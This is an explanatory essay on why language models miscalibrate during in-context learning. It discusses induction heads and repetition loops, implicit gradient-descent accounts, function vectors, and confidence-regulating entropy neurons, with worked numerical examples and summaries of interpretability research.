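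Suppose $k$ is 2, each matching token adds 2 to the score, and there is no start marker. The context contains one full match, followed by C; two half matches, both followed by D; and twenty positions with no match, followed by other tokens. The full match has a weight of $e^4$ = 54.6, the half matches have a combined weight of 2 × $e^2$ = 14.8, and the remaining positions have a combined weight of 20. The circuit therefore gives C a probability of 61%, D 17%, and the other tokens 22% between them. If each matching token added 5 instead, C would get 99%, and the circuit would in effect count only full matches.

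D'Angelo and colleagues report that trained transformers showed the predicted attention patterns and matched or outperformed classical counting methods, so the circuit doesn't necessarily copy too much. The parameters $\beta$ and $\kappa$ determine how strongly it responds to a match. Training fits them to the training text, and they stay fixed afterward. Errors should therefore appear when a match in the context means something different from what it meant in training.

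### How a boost becomes a loop

In a full language model, an induction head's output adds to the scores, or logits, that the softmax turns into probabilities. Raising one token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds by about 2.7. Take a token with a probability of 10% in some context, and let each earlier occurrence after the same context add one logit (these figures are invented). The last column shows a rule that agrees on the first occurrence but adds a fixed amount of weight each time, as the formula above does:

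| Earlier occurrences | One logit each | Fixed weight each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 45% | 33% |
| 3 | 69% | 41% |
| 4 | 86% | 47% |

Real heads may fall somewhere between the columns. A single head's attention weights sum to one, which limits how much it can boost a token, although several heads can boost the same token.

When the model samples, each repeat raises the chance of another. This feedback is absent when a person is writing, because the model's probabilities don't affect what comes next. Under the one-logit rule, a token that has occurred four times has a 78% chance of recurring at every later opportunity. Lower temperatures make this worse. Halving the temperature doubles the log-odds in a two-way choice, so an 86% chance of repeating becomes 97%.

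Training still rewards the boost, because a word's earlier use in human text helps predict its later use. A surname that appears once in an article, for example, will probably appear again. If writers who have used the token once in this context use it again 23% of the time, raising its probability from 10% to 23% cuts the expected log loss from 0.615 to 0.542.

The argument so far has a gap. If the model's probabilities matched human frequencies in every context, its samples at temperature 1 would repeat as often as people do. For loops to be an error at that temperature, the boost has to be right on average but wrong in the kind of text the model generates, which could easily happen. Suppose that in 95% of the human passages where a phrase has occurred four times, the author has a reason to repeat it, as in a song, a table or a legal form, and the phrase recurs 90% of the time. The other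 5% are ordinary prose, where it recurs 10% of the time. The overall rate is 86%, so the model in the table is calibrated. But when the model repeats a phrase by accident in an essay, 86% is 76 percentage points too high. A network could learn to tell essays from songs, but essays where a phrase has occurred four times by accident are so rare in training text that getting them wrong adds very little to the training loss.

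On this view, a model should give any token that would extend a match with its own earlier output a higher probability than human continuations justify. This error should grow with the number of matches. In human text, the number of matches should predict little error. Rewording the repeated passages should weaken the effect, which would not happen if the model were updating on the claims they make.

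Repetition loops should make a model's predictions less spread out, but Cao and colleagues found that base models' predictions become more spread out as they continue their own text. This limits how common loops can be. Copying errors are presumably a minority of errors in freely sampled text, and a bigger problem when software always picks the most likely token.

### What happens inside looping models

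Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the most direct claim that induction heads cause loops, in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, a preprint since withdrawn. They asked chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters to repeat a token between 2 and 512 times. The models mostly repeated it too many times, and the excess grew with the target. To find the heads responsible, they patched activations on strings of random tokens and kept the 2% of heads that did most to restore copying. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, these heads' share of the total influence rose sharply during the repetition task but stayed fairly low on ordinary benchmarks. They then divided the heads' output by log(*t* + 2), where *t* is the generation step number.

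According to the text, the model then followed counts accurately up to 512, but the results table gives 118.9 repetitions for that target. Dividing by *t*, which weakens the heads far more, gave 186.7, and halving their output didn't stop the runaway repetition at all. If the heads simply caused the loop, the biggest cut should have left the fewest repetitions. The paper also doesn't report the effect of weakening randomly chosen heads by the same amount. Since the user had asked for repetition, copying was correct until the model reached the target, and the model's error was failing to stop there.

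Loops that arise on their own may have a different origin. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave Pythia-1.4B the first 50 characters of 16,000 human sentences and always took the most likely next token. About 82% of the continuations fell into repetition. For each looping phrase, they made a second prompt containing only that phrase, written twice. Both prompts led to the same output. After the natural text, the model gave the repeated tokens high probability from the first cycle, but after the bare copies, the probability started much lower and climbed steeply over the first few cycles.

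Mahaut and Franzon also translated each head's output into vocabulary scores. Two heads promoted the loop in both conditions, but after natural text they reached full strength only at the second cycle, when the context held enough repetition to match. Many heads contributed a little to the natural loops, and none clearly counteracted them. This suggests that copying heads strengthen a loop that other components have started. But the study did not disable any heads, so it can't show whether the loops would have ended without them.

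MLP neurons are also involved in repetition. *Repetition Neurons* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2024) compared the layers that contain neurons linked to repetition with the layers that contain induction heads. The two sets of layers partly overlapped in Gemma-2B but matched poorly in Pythia and LLaMA. A follow-up, *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025), reduced repetition while preserving in-context learning by ablating components according to their depth. This would be hard if the same components were responsible for both everywhere. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) studied features, which are internal activation patterns that tend to accompany one property of the text. Activating the features tied to repetition changed a repetition score by about 0.6 in GPT-2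 Small, and by less in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Deactivating them reduced repetition.

### Loops in newer models

According to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), looping eased as models grew and instruction-tuning data improved, then returned in severe form with models trained to reason at length. Their training text contains a lot of backtracking and rechecking, which gives loops a natural starting point. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) found that large reasoning models attend mostly to the start of the context and to the most recent tokens. Once repeated text fills the recent part, attention to it rises abnormally, and the model becomes more confident of repeating it. The copying account predicts this feedback, although the repetition could also be driving the attention.

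The best intervention evidence comes from *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which studied four Gemma 4 chat models. These models tend to loop when a user asks for a long factual list. Asked for the 88 constellations, the smallest model got most of its first 47 entries right and then wrote "Volans" for all the rest. It looped in seven of eight attempts at this prompt.

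Lazaridis and colleagues ranked components by their effect on the probability of the looping token, then edited the weights of the top candidates and checked complete outputs. The final edits changed two neurons in the smallest model, three in the next, 1,062 in the 31-billion-parameter model, and three expert modules (MLP blocks that the network switches between) in the fourth. On prompts and random seeds not used to choose the edits, the number of outputs with loops fell from 46 of 384 to 12, with no statistically detectable loss on general benchmarks.

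None of the edited components is an attention head, so an edit can reduce looping without changing the induction circuit. The edited neurons might amplify a copying signal from earlier layers, or they might do something unrelated to copying. The rankings don't show which, because they changed from one looping output to the next, even for the same prompt. For the model with expert modules, and for the smallest model when it reasoned first, the tests found no clear difference between the chosen edits and random ones of the same size. Lazaridis and colleagues don't claim to have found a universal loop circuit.

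They also tested a cruder remedy, a penalty that lowers the score of every token already used. A setting of 1.15 reduced loops in several cases. At 1.30, 22 of one model's 30 attempts at a Rust program ran to the length limit, and refusals turned into phrases like "I cannot help with thus". Much of the repetition in good text is necessary, so a model that copied far less would make other mistakes.

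Training data has some influence on which models loop. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, reviews experiments in which repetition in the training text caused repetition in the output, and a 2026 finding that the frequency of repeated word pairs governs whether induction heads form at all. Her own comparison suggests that other factors matter too. It starts each of 17 models from 96 random pairs of tokens, repeatedly takes the most likely next token given only the last two, and counts how many runs end stuck on a single token. Pythia-160M got stuck in 43% of runs and GPT-Neo-125M in 5%, though both are transformers of similar size trained on the same corpus. But a two-token window gives an induction head almost nothing to match, and nine tokens of preceding text can change a model's result, so the comparison provides little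 evidence about induction heads in particular.

A long run of matches doesn't always lead to more copying. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) studies models that drift into unrelated text when a user asks them to repeat one word. It links this failure to attention sinks, the disproportionate attention that heads pay to the first token.

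### Heads that hold copying back

Some attention heads suppress copying. *Copy Suppression* (2023), by McDougall and colleagues, explains the main role of one such head in GPT-2 Small. When earlier layers favour a token that has already appeared in the context, the head attends to that appearance and lowers the token's score. In "Anna gave the keys to Ben, and Ben thanked", copying could raise the score for a third "Ben", and lowering that score leaves "Anna" as the top prediction.

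When a model has a head that suppresses copying, the error depends on how strong suppression is relative to copying. Suppose each occurrence of a token adds one to its logit through copying, and suppression removes half of that. A token that starts at 10% probability then reaches 45% after four occurrences. If suppression fails, the token reaches 86%, and the model over-copies by more with each occurrence. If suppression is too strong, the model gives too little probability to names and terms that a writer would have to reuse.

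Suppression also makes ablation results harder to interpret. Disabling a copying head removes the signal that the suppressing head responds to, so suppression weakens too. The output therefore changes by less than the copying head's real contribution. Interpretability researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Because of it, a small effect from ablating induction heads is weak evidence that they don't matter.

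It is unclear whether the balance holds in current models. McDougall and colleagues saw some of the same behaviour in larger models but had no mechanistic understanding of it there. In Mahaut and Franzon's copy-only prompts, some heads opposed the loop, and more did so with each cycle, but the loop continued. Those could be suppressing heads that the copying heads outweighed, but the study doesn't establish their role. Neurons that adjust the spread of the whole output distribution might also limit repetition.

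### Copying as a filler for missing knowledge

A model may also repeat itself because it has no strong alternative. Suppose a model is listing constellations, and its copying circuit adds three logits to the last one named. If the model recalls the next constellation, and the right name leads by six logits before the boost, copying raises the probability of the repeated name only from 0.2% to 5%. If recall fails and twenty names, including the repeated one, are equally likely before the boost, copying raises that probability from 5% to 51%. The copying circuit adds the same boost in both cases, so the difference comes from the components that recall facts.

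Mahaut and Franzon cite 2024 work that describes repetition as a fallback under uncertainty, more common in smaller and less extensively trained models. The Gemma loops also fit this explanation. When the two larger models wrote at greater length after the edits, their remaining failures shifted toward what Lazaridis and colleagues call doom looping, in which a model generates thousands of tokens revisiting one fact it can't recall. The edits had suppressed the repetition without supplying the missing knowledge. Lazaridis and colleagues say the pattern is consistent with a gap in knowledge, but they don't establish the cause.

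Even so, a calibrated model that did not know the answer would give each of the twenty names 5%, so a probability of 51% is an error that copying adds. Loops would then start where the model lacks knowledge, and copying would determine how confident it becomes in them. Pythia's natural loops complicate this explanation, because the model was already confident in them before the shared copying heads reached full strength.

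To separate these two explanations, an experimenter could paste the same few repeated entries into a list the model can finish and a list it can't, then weaken the induction heads in each. If copying only fills gaps in the model's knowledge, the repeats should have little effect in the first list. If it also inflates the model's confidence, weakening the heads in the second list should bring the repeated entry back toward its one-in-twenty share, without making the right name more likely than the other candidates.

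## The view that the model runs an imperfect learning algorithm

Someone who sees the pairs 1 → 2, 2 → 4 and 3 → 6, and then the input 5, can answer 10. A circuit could not copy that answer from the examples, because 10 doesn't appear in them, and a circuit that returned the output paired with the most similar earlier input would answer 6. To get 10, a network has to infer the rule. One hypothesis is that transformers do this with an implicit optimiser, a learning procedure such as gradient descent that runs inside the forward pass. The procedure adjusts a small temporary model held in the network's activations, while the network's weights stay fixed.

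If this view is right, flaws in the learning algorithm become errors in the output. The algorithm could take steps of the wrong size, pair inputs with the wrong outputs, or fit the wrong task. An observer might then predict an error from simple features of the prompt, such as the number of examples.

### A gradient step in one attention layer

Gradient descent changes a model's parameters in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Take a linear model that predicts $w\cdot x$ for an input $x$, and a prompt with $n$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$. The summed squared loss is

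$$L(w)=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-w\cdot x_i)^2$$

Starting from $w=0$, one step of size $\eta$ gives new parameters $w_1$ and a prediction $\hat y$ for a new input $x$:

$$w_1=\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i,\qquad \hat y=\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,(x_i\cdot x)$$

An attention head can compute the second expression directly. The query is the new input $x$, the keys are the earlier inputs $x_i$, and the values are their outputs $y_i$. The head weights each value by $x_i\cdot x$ and adds up the results. With the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 and a step size of 0.2, $w_1$ is 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2, so the head outputs 6 for an input of 3.

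*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gave a construction of this kind for linear attention, which leaves out the softmax step that makes a head's weights add up to one. Linear weights can be negative, and their total can grow with the number of examples. The construction also needs each input and its output in the same token. If they are in separate tokens, an earlier layer has to copy them into one first, much as a previous-token head does for an induction head.

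*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) showed that a transformer could also run a more exact method, which updates a regularised least-squares solution one example at a time. These constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

### What small trained transformers do

Training a single layer of linear attention produces weights that perform a step of gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues trained such a layer on random linear problems, each with ten examples and ten input dimensions. Its predictions almost exactly matched those of one gradient step with a well-tuned step size. After a simple rescaling, averaging the trained weights with weights built by hand to perform that step gave the same loss. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) later proved that,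 for this kind of layer and data, a gradient step gives the lowest possible loss.

The match with gradient descent is less exact in more realistic networks. Linear models with several layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues could match them only with a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step and has extra constants to tune. One softmax head could not match a gradient step, and two heads came closer but did not match it exactly.

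Akyürek and colleagues trained full transformers, with softmax and MLP layers, and compared their predictions with several textbook methods. On noiseless problems with eight input dimensions, the closest method depended on depth. One-layer models were closest to a gradient step, though the fit was poor. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large parameters. Models with eight or more layers matched ordinary least squares. In a separate four-dimensional problem, probes could recover the sum $\sum y_i x_i$ from the activations around layer 7 and the fitted parameters around layer 12. That order is consistent with an algorithm that first combines the examples and then solves for the parameters, though probes alone can't confirm it.

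In these experiments, each training sequence was already a list of examples to learn from. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) came closer to how language models train, because its models learned to predict the next item in sequences of number vectors. Each sequence was generated by its own hidden rule. The first layer learned to combine neighbouring items into input-output pairs for the later layers to use. As the context grew, the error of seven-layer softmax transformers fell almost exactly as it did for seven steps of an optimiser the researchers had designed. The match is more convincing because they had tuned the optimiser for its own performance, without fitting it to the transformers.

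This second study also distinguishes the optimiser account from the copying account. An induction head needs softmax to pick out the best match, while the proposed optimiser combines all the examples roughly linearly. Von Oswald and colleagues replaced single softmax layers with linear ones and found that replacing any layer after the first barely changed performance, as long as the inputs had enough dimensions. The first layer needed its softmax, presumably because it does the copying.

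### The error from a fixed step size

A simple case shows what one imperfect step could do to a prediction. Suppose every example is a single number, equal to an unknown quantity $w$ plus noise with a variance of 1, and that $w$ itself comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If $n$ examples have an average of $\bar y$, the best estimate of $w$, by Bayes' rule, is

$$\hat w_{\text{Bayes}}=\frac{n}{n+1}\,\bar y$$

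With few examples the estimate stays closer to zero, because the average could be mostly noise. One gradient step from zero on the summed squared loss, with a step size of 1/4, instead gives

$$\hat w_{\text{step}}=\frac{n}{4}\,\bar y$$

The table gives each estimate as a multiple of $\bar y$. The last column uses the average loss per example instead of the sum, with a step size of 3/4.

| Examples | Bayesian estimate | Step on summed loss (1/4) | Step on average loss (3/4) |
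|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 2.00 | 0.75 |

On the summed loss, the step matches the Bayesian estimate at three examples, but it responds too weakly to one example and far too strongly to eight. If eight examples average 3, the step predicts 6, while the best estimate is 2.67. With eight examples, the step's expected squared error is 1.5, compared with 1.0 for ignoring the examples.

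If the loss is averaged instead of summed and the step size stays at 1/4, the estimate is always a quarter of $\bar y$, so the learner underreacts at every length. With a step size of 3/4, the errors are the reverse of those under the summed loss, and the learner overreacts to one or two examples and underreacts to long lists. Linear attention sums its examples and softmax attention averages them, so the direction of the error depends on which type of attention the model uses.

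The step size of 1/4 is the best choice for a layer trained only on prompts with three examples, and in general the best step size for a fixed $n$ is $1/(n+1)$. Training on prompts of different lengths doesn't remove the problem. If the prompts have one to eight examples with equal frequency, the best single step size is 0.15, so the layer underreacts to five or fewer examples and overreacts to six or more. Training can't correct this, because one such layer can't change its step size with $n$.

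This example is much simpler than a language model, which has many layers and could take more steps. More steps don't necessarily help, though. Repeated steps on the same summed loss, if they converge, end at the plain average $\bar y$, which is twice the Bayesian estimate when there is one example. With eight examples they don't converge, and the estimate alternates between $2\bar y$ and 0. In 2022 experiments, von Oswald and colleagues similarly found that when they applied a trained layer repeatedly, its predictions quickly diverged unless they scaled each update down.

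Akyürek and colleagues provide the better evidence against large errors of this kind. When they added noise to the examples, their large transformers' predictions matched Bayes-optimal ridge regression at every noise level they tried. A deep enough network can therefore learn to adjust its predictions by the right amount, at least on problems like those in its training. If step-size errors occur in large models, they should mostly appear where the prompt differs from the training data.

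Input scale is one such difference. In one dimension, doubling all the inputs also doubles the outputs, so the sum $\sum y_i x_i$ and the estimated slope become four times as large, although the true slope hasn't changed. Von Oswald and colleagues trained their single layer on inputs between −1 and 1. Its loss rose steeply on larger inputs, and so did the loss of a gradient step tuned on the training range.

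### Wrong pairs

A learner must also match each output to its input. The 2023 models had learned to pair every item with the one before it, which is correct for a continuous sequence. Von Oswald and colleagues then gave them lists of separate examples, in the order input, output, input, output. The models still paired every item with the one before it, so they also paired each example's output with the next example's input, as if the first had produced the second. In a list of $n$ examples, this adds $n-1$ false pairs to the $n$ real ones.

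The first example does not have this problem, but with two examples, one pair in three is false. In the experiments, the loss rose briefly before falling, and so did the loss of a plain least-squares learner with the same faulty pairing. Other researchers had already reported a similar rise in large language models, under the name early ascent. Faulty pairing is one possible cause, but nobody has traced the effect to it in a language model.

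This error would be predictable and would depend on format. It should be worst for the second or third example, and clear boundaries between examples should reduce it.

### Memorised tasks and general rules

A network can handle a prompt by recognising a task from its training or by applying a general method that also works on new tasks. Suppose a small model was trained on two tasks, $w=2$ and $w=-2$, and is given four examples with an average of 0.5, again with unit noise. If it considers only those two tasks, the odds in favour of $w=2$ are about 3,000 to 1, and it predicts 2. The general rule from the last example, $n/(n+1)$ times the average, predicts 0.4.

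If the task is new, the memorising model's answer overshoots toward a familiar task, with great confidence. If the task really is $w=2$, the general rule gives an answer that is much too cautious. An observer who knew which strategy the model was using, and whether the task was familiar, could predict the direction of the error in both cases.

The number of different training tasks seems to determine which strategy the model uses. In the 2022 experiments, von Oswald and colleagues also trained their linear layer on fixed sets of tasks. The layer did not learn a gradient step when the set was very small, but it matched one almost perfectly when the set had more than about 2,000 tasks.

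Later work studies this competition directly. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós and colleagues, 2023) links it to the variety of tasks in training. The term "non-Bayesian" fits because a strict Bayesian who knew the finite list of training tasks would never predict as though other tasks were possible. *Competition dynamics shape algorithmic phases of in-context learning* (Park and colleagues, 2024) examines how competing strategies shape the phases of learning, and *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) offers a rational account of which strategies appear.

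Language models are trained on an enormous variety of tasks, but some appear far more often than others. A model could plausibly learn a general method for sorting headlines but memorise the answer to a famous puzzle. It would then be most likely to err on a prompt that closely resembles the puzzle but changes one condition.

### Compressing examples into a vector

The best evidence that language models form a temporary representation of a task comes from function vectors, which Todd and colleagues and Hendel and colleagues both described in 2023. Hendel's group called them task vectors. The idea is that the network condenses the examples into an internal vector that encodes the task, and later layers apply it to the new input.

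Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted function vectors by activation patching. They took prompts that show a consistent relation, such as hot → cold and big → small, and made corrupted versions in which the inputs no longer relate to the outputs. For each attention head, they pasted its average activation on the intact prompts into a run on a corrupted prompt and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. Only a few heads had a measurable effect. The function vector is the sum of the top heads' outputs. They inserted it by adding it to the residual stream at the last token of another prompt.

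They did this for seven relations in four models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each relation appeared in open-ended English questions, open-ended questions involving another language, and multiple-choice questions. The function vectors for "antonym" were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. They should have been similar in all three formats if a function vector encoded only the relation.

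Opiełka and colleagues then searched for heads whose activity grouped prompts by relation, whatever the format. They called the sums of these heads' outputs concept vectors. The two groups of heads lie at similar depths but share almost no heads. In all four models, the top five heads in one group did not overlap with the top five in the other.

Inserting the vectors showed what this means for the output. One prompt gave three antonyms, then two translations into French, and then the word "salty". Llama-3.1-70B gave 49% to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which token gained the most probability after each insertion, in percentage points:

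| Antonym examples came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open-ended French | "su", +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The French function vector promoted the beginnings of French words for "sweet", and the multiple-choice one promoted punctuation. Concept vectors had more consistent effects across formats, but function vectors usually had stronger effects when the format matched. Patching between formats again identified the function-vector heads, so these heads seem to drive the answer.

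A vector that mixes the relation with the format could produce answers that none of the examples support. Suppose half the examples in a prompt give English antonyms and half give French translations. Given the word "salty", a calibrated model might split its probability between "sweet" and the French for "salty". But if the vector stores two separate choices (opposite or same meaning, and English or French), each at 50%, the model would give 25% to each of the four combinations. Two of these, a French antonym and the unchanged word "salty", match none of the examples. Opiełka and colleagues didn't test for this blending, but their results make it plausible.

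The mixed prompt also suggests that order matters. It contained more antonyms than translations, yet without intervention the models tended to continue with the translations, which came last. An observer might therefore expect a model to put too much weight on the most recent task. Whether this is an error depends on how often writers who switch tasks go back to the first one.

### Bigger updates after surprising examples

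Gradient descent is error-driven, meaning that an example changes the model more when the model predicted it badly. *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?* (Zhou, Frank and McCoy, 2025) used a test from psycholinguistics to look for this property in pretrained language models.

English speakers can describe a transfer with either a double-object sentence ("the nurse handed the patient a towel") or a prepositional one ("the nurse handed a towel to the patient"). People tend to reuse whichever structure they have just read. This tendency is stronger when the structure they read is unusual for its verb, which psychologists call the inverse frequency effect.

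Zhou and colleagues built 92,400 pairs of sentences around 22 verbs, with no words in common between the two sentences in a pair. They used the model's own probabilities to measure each verb's bias toward the prepositional form over the double-object form. They then placed the first sentence in the context and measured how the probability of a prepositional second sentence, relative to its double-object version, varied with the first verb's bias. The expected slope is negative whichever form the first sentence takes. A double-object sentence is more surprising when its verb usually takes the prepositional form, so it should push the model further from that form. A prepositional sentence is less surprising with such a verb, so it should give the prepositional form a smaller boost.

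These are the slopes for sentences in which the recipient was a pronoun, with asterisks where the 95% confidence interval excludes zero:

| Model | After a double-object sentence | After a prepositional sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | −0.037 | +0.011 |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.086* | −0.020 |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.099* | −0.059* |
| GPT-3 (davinci-002) | −0.078* | −0.078* |

A slope of −0.099 means that the probability of the prepositional form differs by about five percentage points between verbs whose bias differs by half the scale. None of the GPT-2 models showed a reliable effect. Without pronouns, the slopes for the larger models were still negative, but every confidence interval included zero.

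As a check, Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on single sentences, using actual gradient descent on the weights. The effect then appeared, at least after double-object sentences. It did not appear when the sentence was only in the same model's context, so the model's in-context learning doesn't seem to work like its fine-tuning. All these models date from 2023 or earlier. Zhou and colleagues expect a stronger effect in larger models but did not test any.

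Simple token copying can't explain the result, because the sentence pairs share no words, but Bayesian inference can. Suppose a learner gives a structure a probability of 10%, and holds that belief with the strength of nine earlier observations. One more occurrence raises the probability to 19%, a gain of nine points. If the learner starts at 80% instead, the gain is only two points. In this simple case, the Bayesian update is exactly proportional to the prediction error, so the inverse frequency effect doesn't distinguish gradient descent from inference about a source.

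The effect also isn't an error in itself, unless the model's shift differs in size from the shift in comparable human text.

### The dispute over language models

The theory started with small networks. In the talk *Mechanistic Interpretability of In-Context Learning*, von Oswald (2023) said that the work did not really study the hypothesis in language models, only in a toy setting. The 2022 paper likewise says that its findings on linear attention probably explain only part of a complex process.

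Critics think these results don't justify the same conclusion about language models. Shen and colleagues, whose argument Zhou and colleagues summarise, object that many of the demonstrations use networks trained specifically to learn from examples, whereas language models develop this ability through ordinary text prediction. Shen and colleagues also compared in-context learning with gradient descent in real models and found inconsistencies.

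The close match in a single linear layer is also weak evidence about what a deep network would learn, since a deep network has many alternatives. One gradient step on a linear model is a very simple function, and it is the best one available for that layer and data, so successful training would be expected to find it.

Dai and colleagues (2022) went further, arguing in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* that GPT models implicitly perform gradient descent. Their argument depends on rewriting the attention formula to resemble a gradient update. But any linear attention layer can be rewritten this way, even one that has learned nothing, so the rewriting can't show that a particular model is reducing a loss.

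Ordinary few-shot prompts also differ from regression problems. The regression prompt contains all the information that determines the answer, while a prompt about headlines mostly helps the model select which of its existing abilities to use. The finding that random labels barely reduce accuracy fits this description of the headline prompt. In the formula $\eta\sum y_i x_i$, random labels would largely cancel out and leave the learner with almost no information about the task, so the models in that experiment must have identified the task from something other than the pairing of inputs with labels.

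Defenders of this view can answer some of these objections. The 2023 experiments used ordinary next-token prediction and standard transformer layers, so an implicit optimiser doesn't require a special training objective. The theory also allows a network to fit curves, because a linear fit can follow a curve if earlier MLP layers have transformed the inputs. Von Oswald and colleagues demonstrated this with sine waves. GPT-3 could also learn arbitrary label mappings when the examples used them consistently, which requires some way to learn from the input-label pairs.

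But these replies show only that language models could contain an implicit optimiser. None of the studies above has found one in a pretrained model and identified its loss, its step size and the component that carries out the update. Without those details, the hypothesis doesn't predict which way a language model will err. A single step on a summed loss overreacts to long lists of examples, a step on an average loss can underreact to them, and a deep network may have learned to do neither.

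## The view that confidence is set by separate machinery

On this view, some components of a network determine how it ranks the possible answers, while others set how much probability the top answer gets. A network could then use its context correctly and rank the answers in the right order, but still give the top answer 95% when 70% would be accurate. The explanations so far all trace miscalibration to how a model uses its context, but this error may have nothing to do with in-context learning, even when it appears in a few-shot prompt.

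A model's confidence can mean the token probabilities the network assigns to its possible answers, or the confidence it states in words or numbers when a user asks. A model might give "Paris" a probability of 60%, write it, and then report that it is 95% sure. The network predicts the "95" as another token, and the components that produce it may not be the ones that set the 60%.

If one component makes every probability too extreme, a correction that depends only on the probability should remove the error in every context. Such a correction would fail in the earlier headline example, because predictions at 0.60 were too low when the label did not repeat and too high when it did. That error must come from something that responds to the repeated label.

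### Neurons that rescale the output

Just before the output matrix, most transformers normalise the residual stream. In the common version, LayerNorm, the scores for the next token (leaving out some learned constants) are

$$\text{logits}=W_U\,\frac{x-m(x)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x)+\epsilon}}$$

where $x$ is the residual stream, $m(x)$ and $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ are the mean and variance of its entries, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, and $W_U$ is the output matrix. Suppose a component adds a vector to $x$ that $W_U$ maps almost to zero. The vector contributes nearly nothing to the logits directly, but it increases the variance, so everything else in the stream shrinks.

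For example, if the added vector has three times the variance of the rest of the stream, the total variance quadruples, the denominator doubles, and every gap between logits halves. A token that led its only serious rival by 4 logits, with a probability of 98%, now leads by 2 and has a probability of 88%. The order of the tokens stays the same. Doubling the sampling temperature would have the same effect, but the network can add the vector at some positions and not at others.

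Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found neurons that work this way. A neuron is one unit of an MLP layer, and it adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small the stream has 768 dimensions, and the output matrix barely responds to about a dozen directions in it. Some neurons in the last layer, called entropy neurons, have unusually large output weights that point almost entirely in those directions. Training penalises large weights, so these probably do something useful.

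To check the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues set each neuron to its average activation and measured the change in loss twice, once with the normalisation scale free to change and once with it fixed. Fixing the scale removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. Normalisation accounted for about 80% of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only about 40% in Pythia and Gemma.

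On ordinary text, the strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small acts as a hedge. It slightly raises the loss when the model's top prediction is right, and it prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. In one passage, the model strongly but wrongly favoured "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron lowered the model's confidence.

Stolfo and colleagues also describe token-frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of how common the token is. If $f(t)$ is a token's frequency in the training text, the adjusted probability is

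$$p'(t)\propto p(t)\,f(t)^{\beta}$$

with $\beta$ depending on the neuron's activation. When $\beta$ is 0.1, a word 10,000 times as common as another gains a factor of 2.5 in its odds against it. These neurons can move a prediction toward the overall word frequencies, which are a sensible fallback when the context says little about what comes next.

One such neuron in Pythia-410M moved predictions closer to the overall token frequencies by favouring rare tokens, although one would expect it to favour common ones. Stolfo and colleagues infer that, without the neuron, the model would predict common tokens more often than their frequency warrants. If the neuron corrected this only partly, an observer could predict the direction of the remaining error from how common a token is, without looking at the examples in the prompt.

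### A brake on copying

Entropy neurons are not fully separate from in-context learning, because induction heads can activate them. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100 sequences, each with 100 tokens followed by an exact copy. In the second half, loss and entropy fell, as the copying account predicts, and the activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. The researchers then capped individual neurons' activations at their average from the first half. For one neuron, this cut the entropy by up to 70%, so the neuron normally keeps the model from becoming far more certain about repeated text.

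The researchers disabled one induction head by forcing it to attend only to the first token of the sequence, and that neuron's activation dropped. When they also disabled two more induction heads, the activation returned nearly to its level before the repetition began.

An induction head therefore promotes the repeated token and also triggers a component that lowers confidence. Overly strong copying would produce the same overconfident output as a weakness in this component, so an observer couldn't tell from the text alone which was the cause. Disabling induction heads weakens this component, as it does the heads that suppress copying, so such experiments may understate how much induction heads raise confidence.

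Later work gives a mixed picture of how important these neurons are. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), ablating the three strongest ones in GPT-2 Medium lowered entropy by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. The neurons could still matter for calibration, because the loss is nearly flat around the scale that minimises it, so a small change of scale there affects entropy much more than loss. However, a 3% change in entropy is modest.

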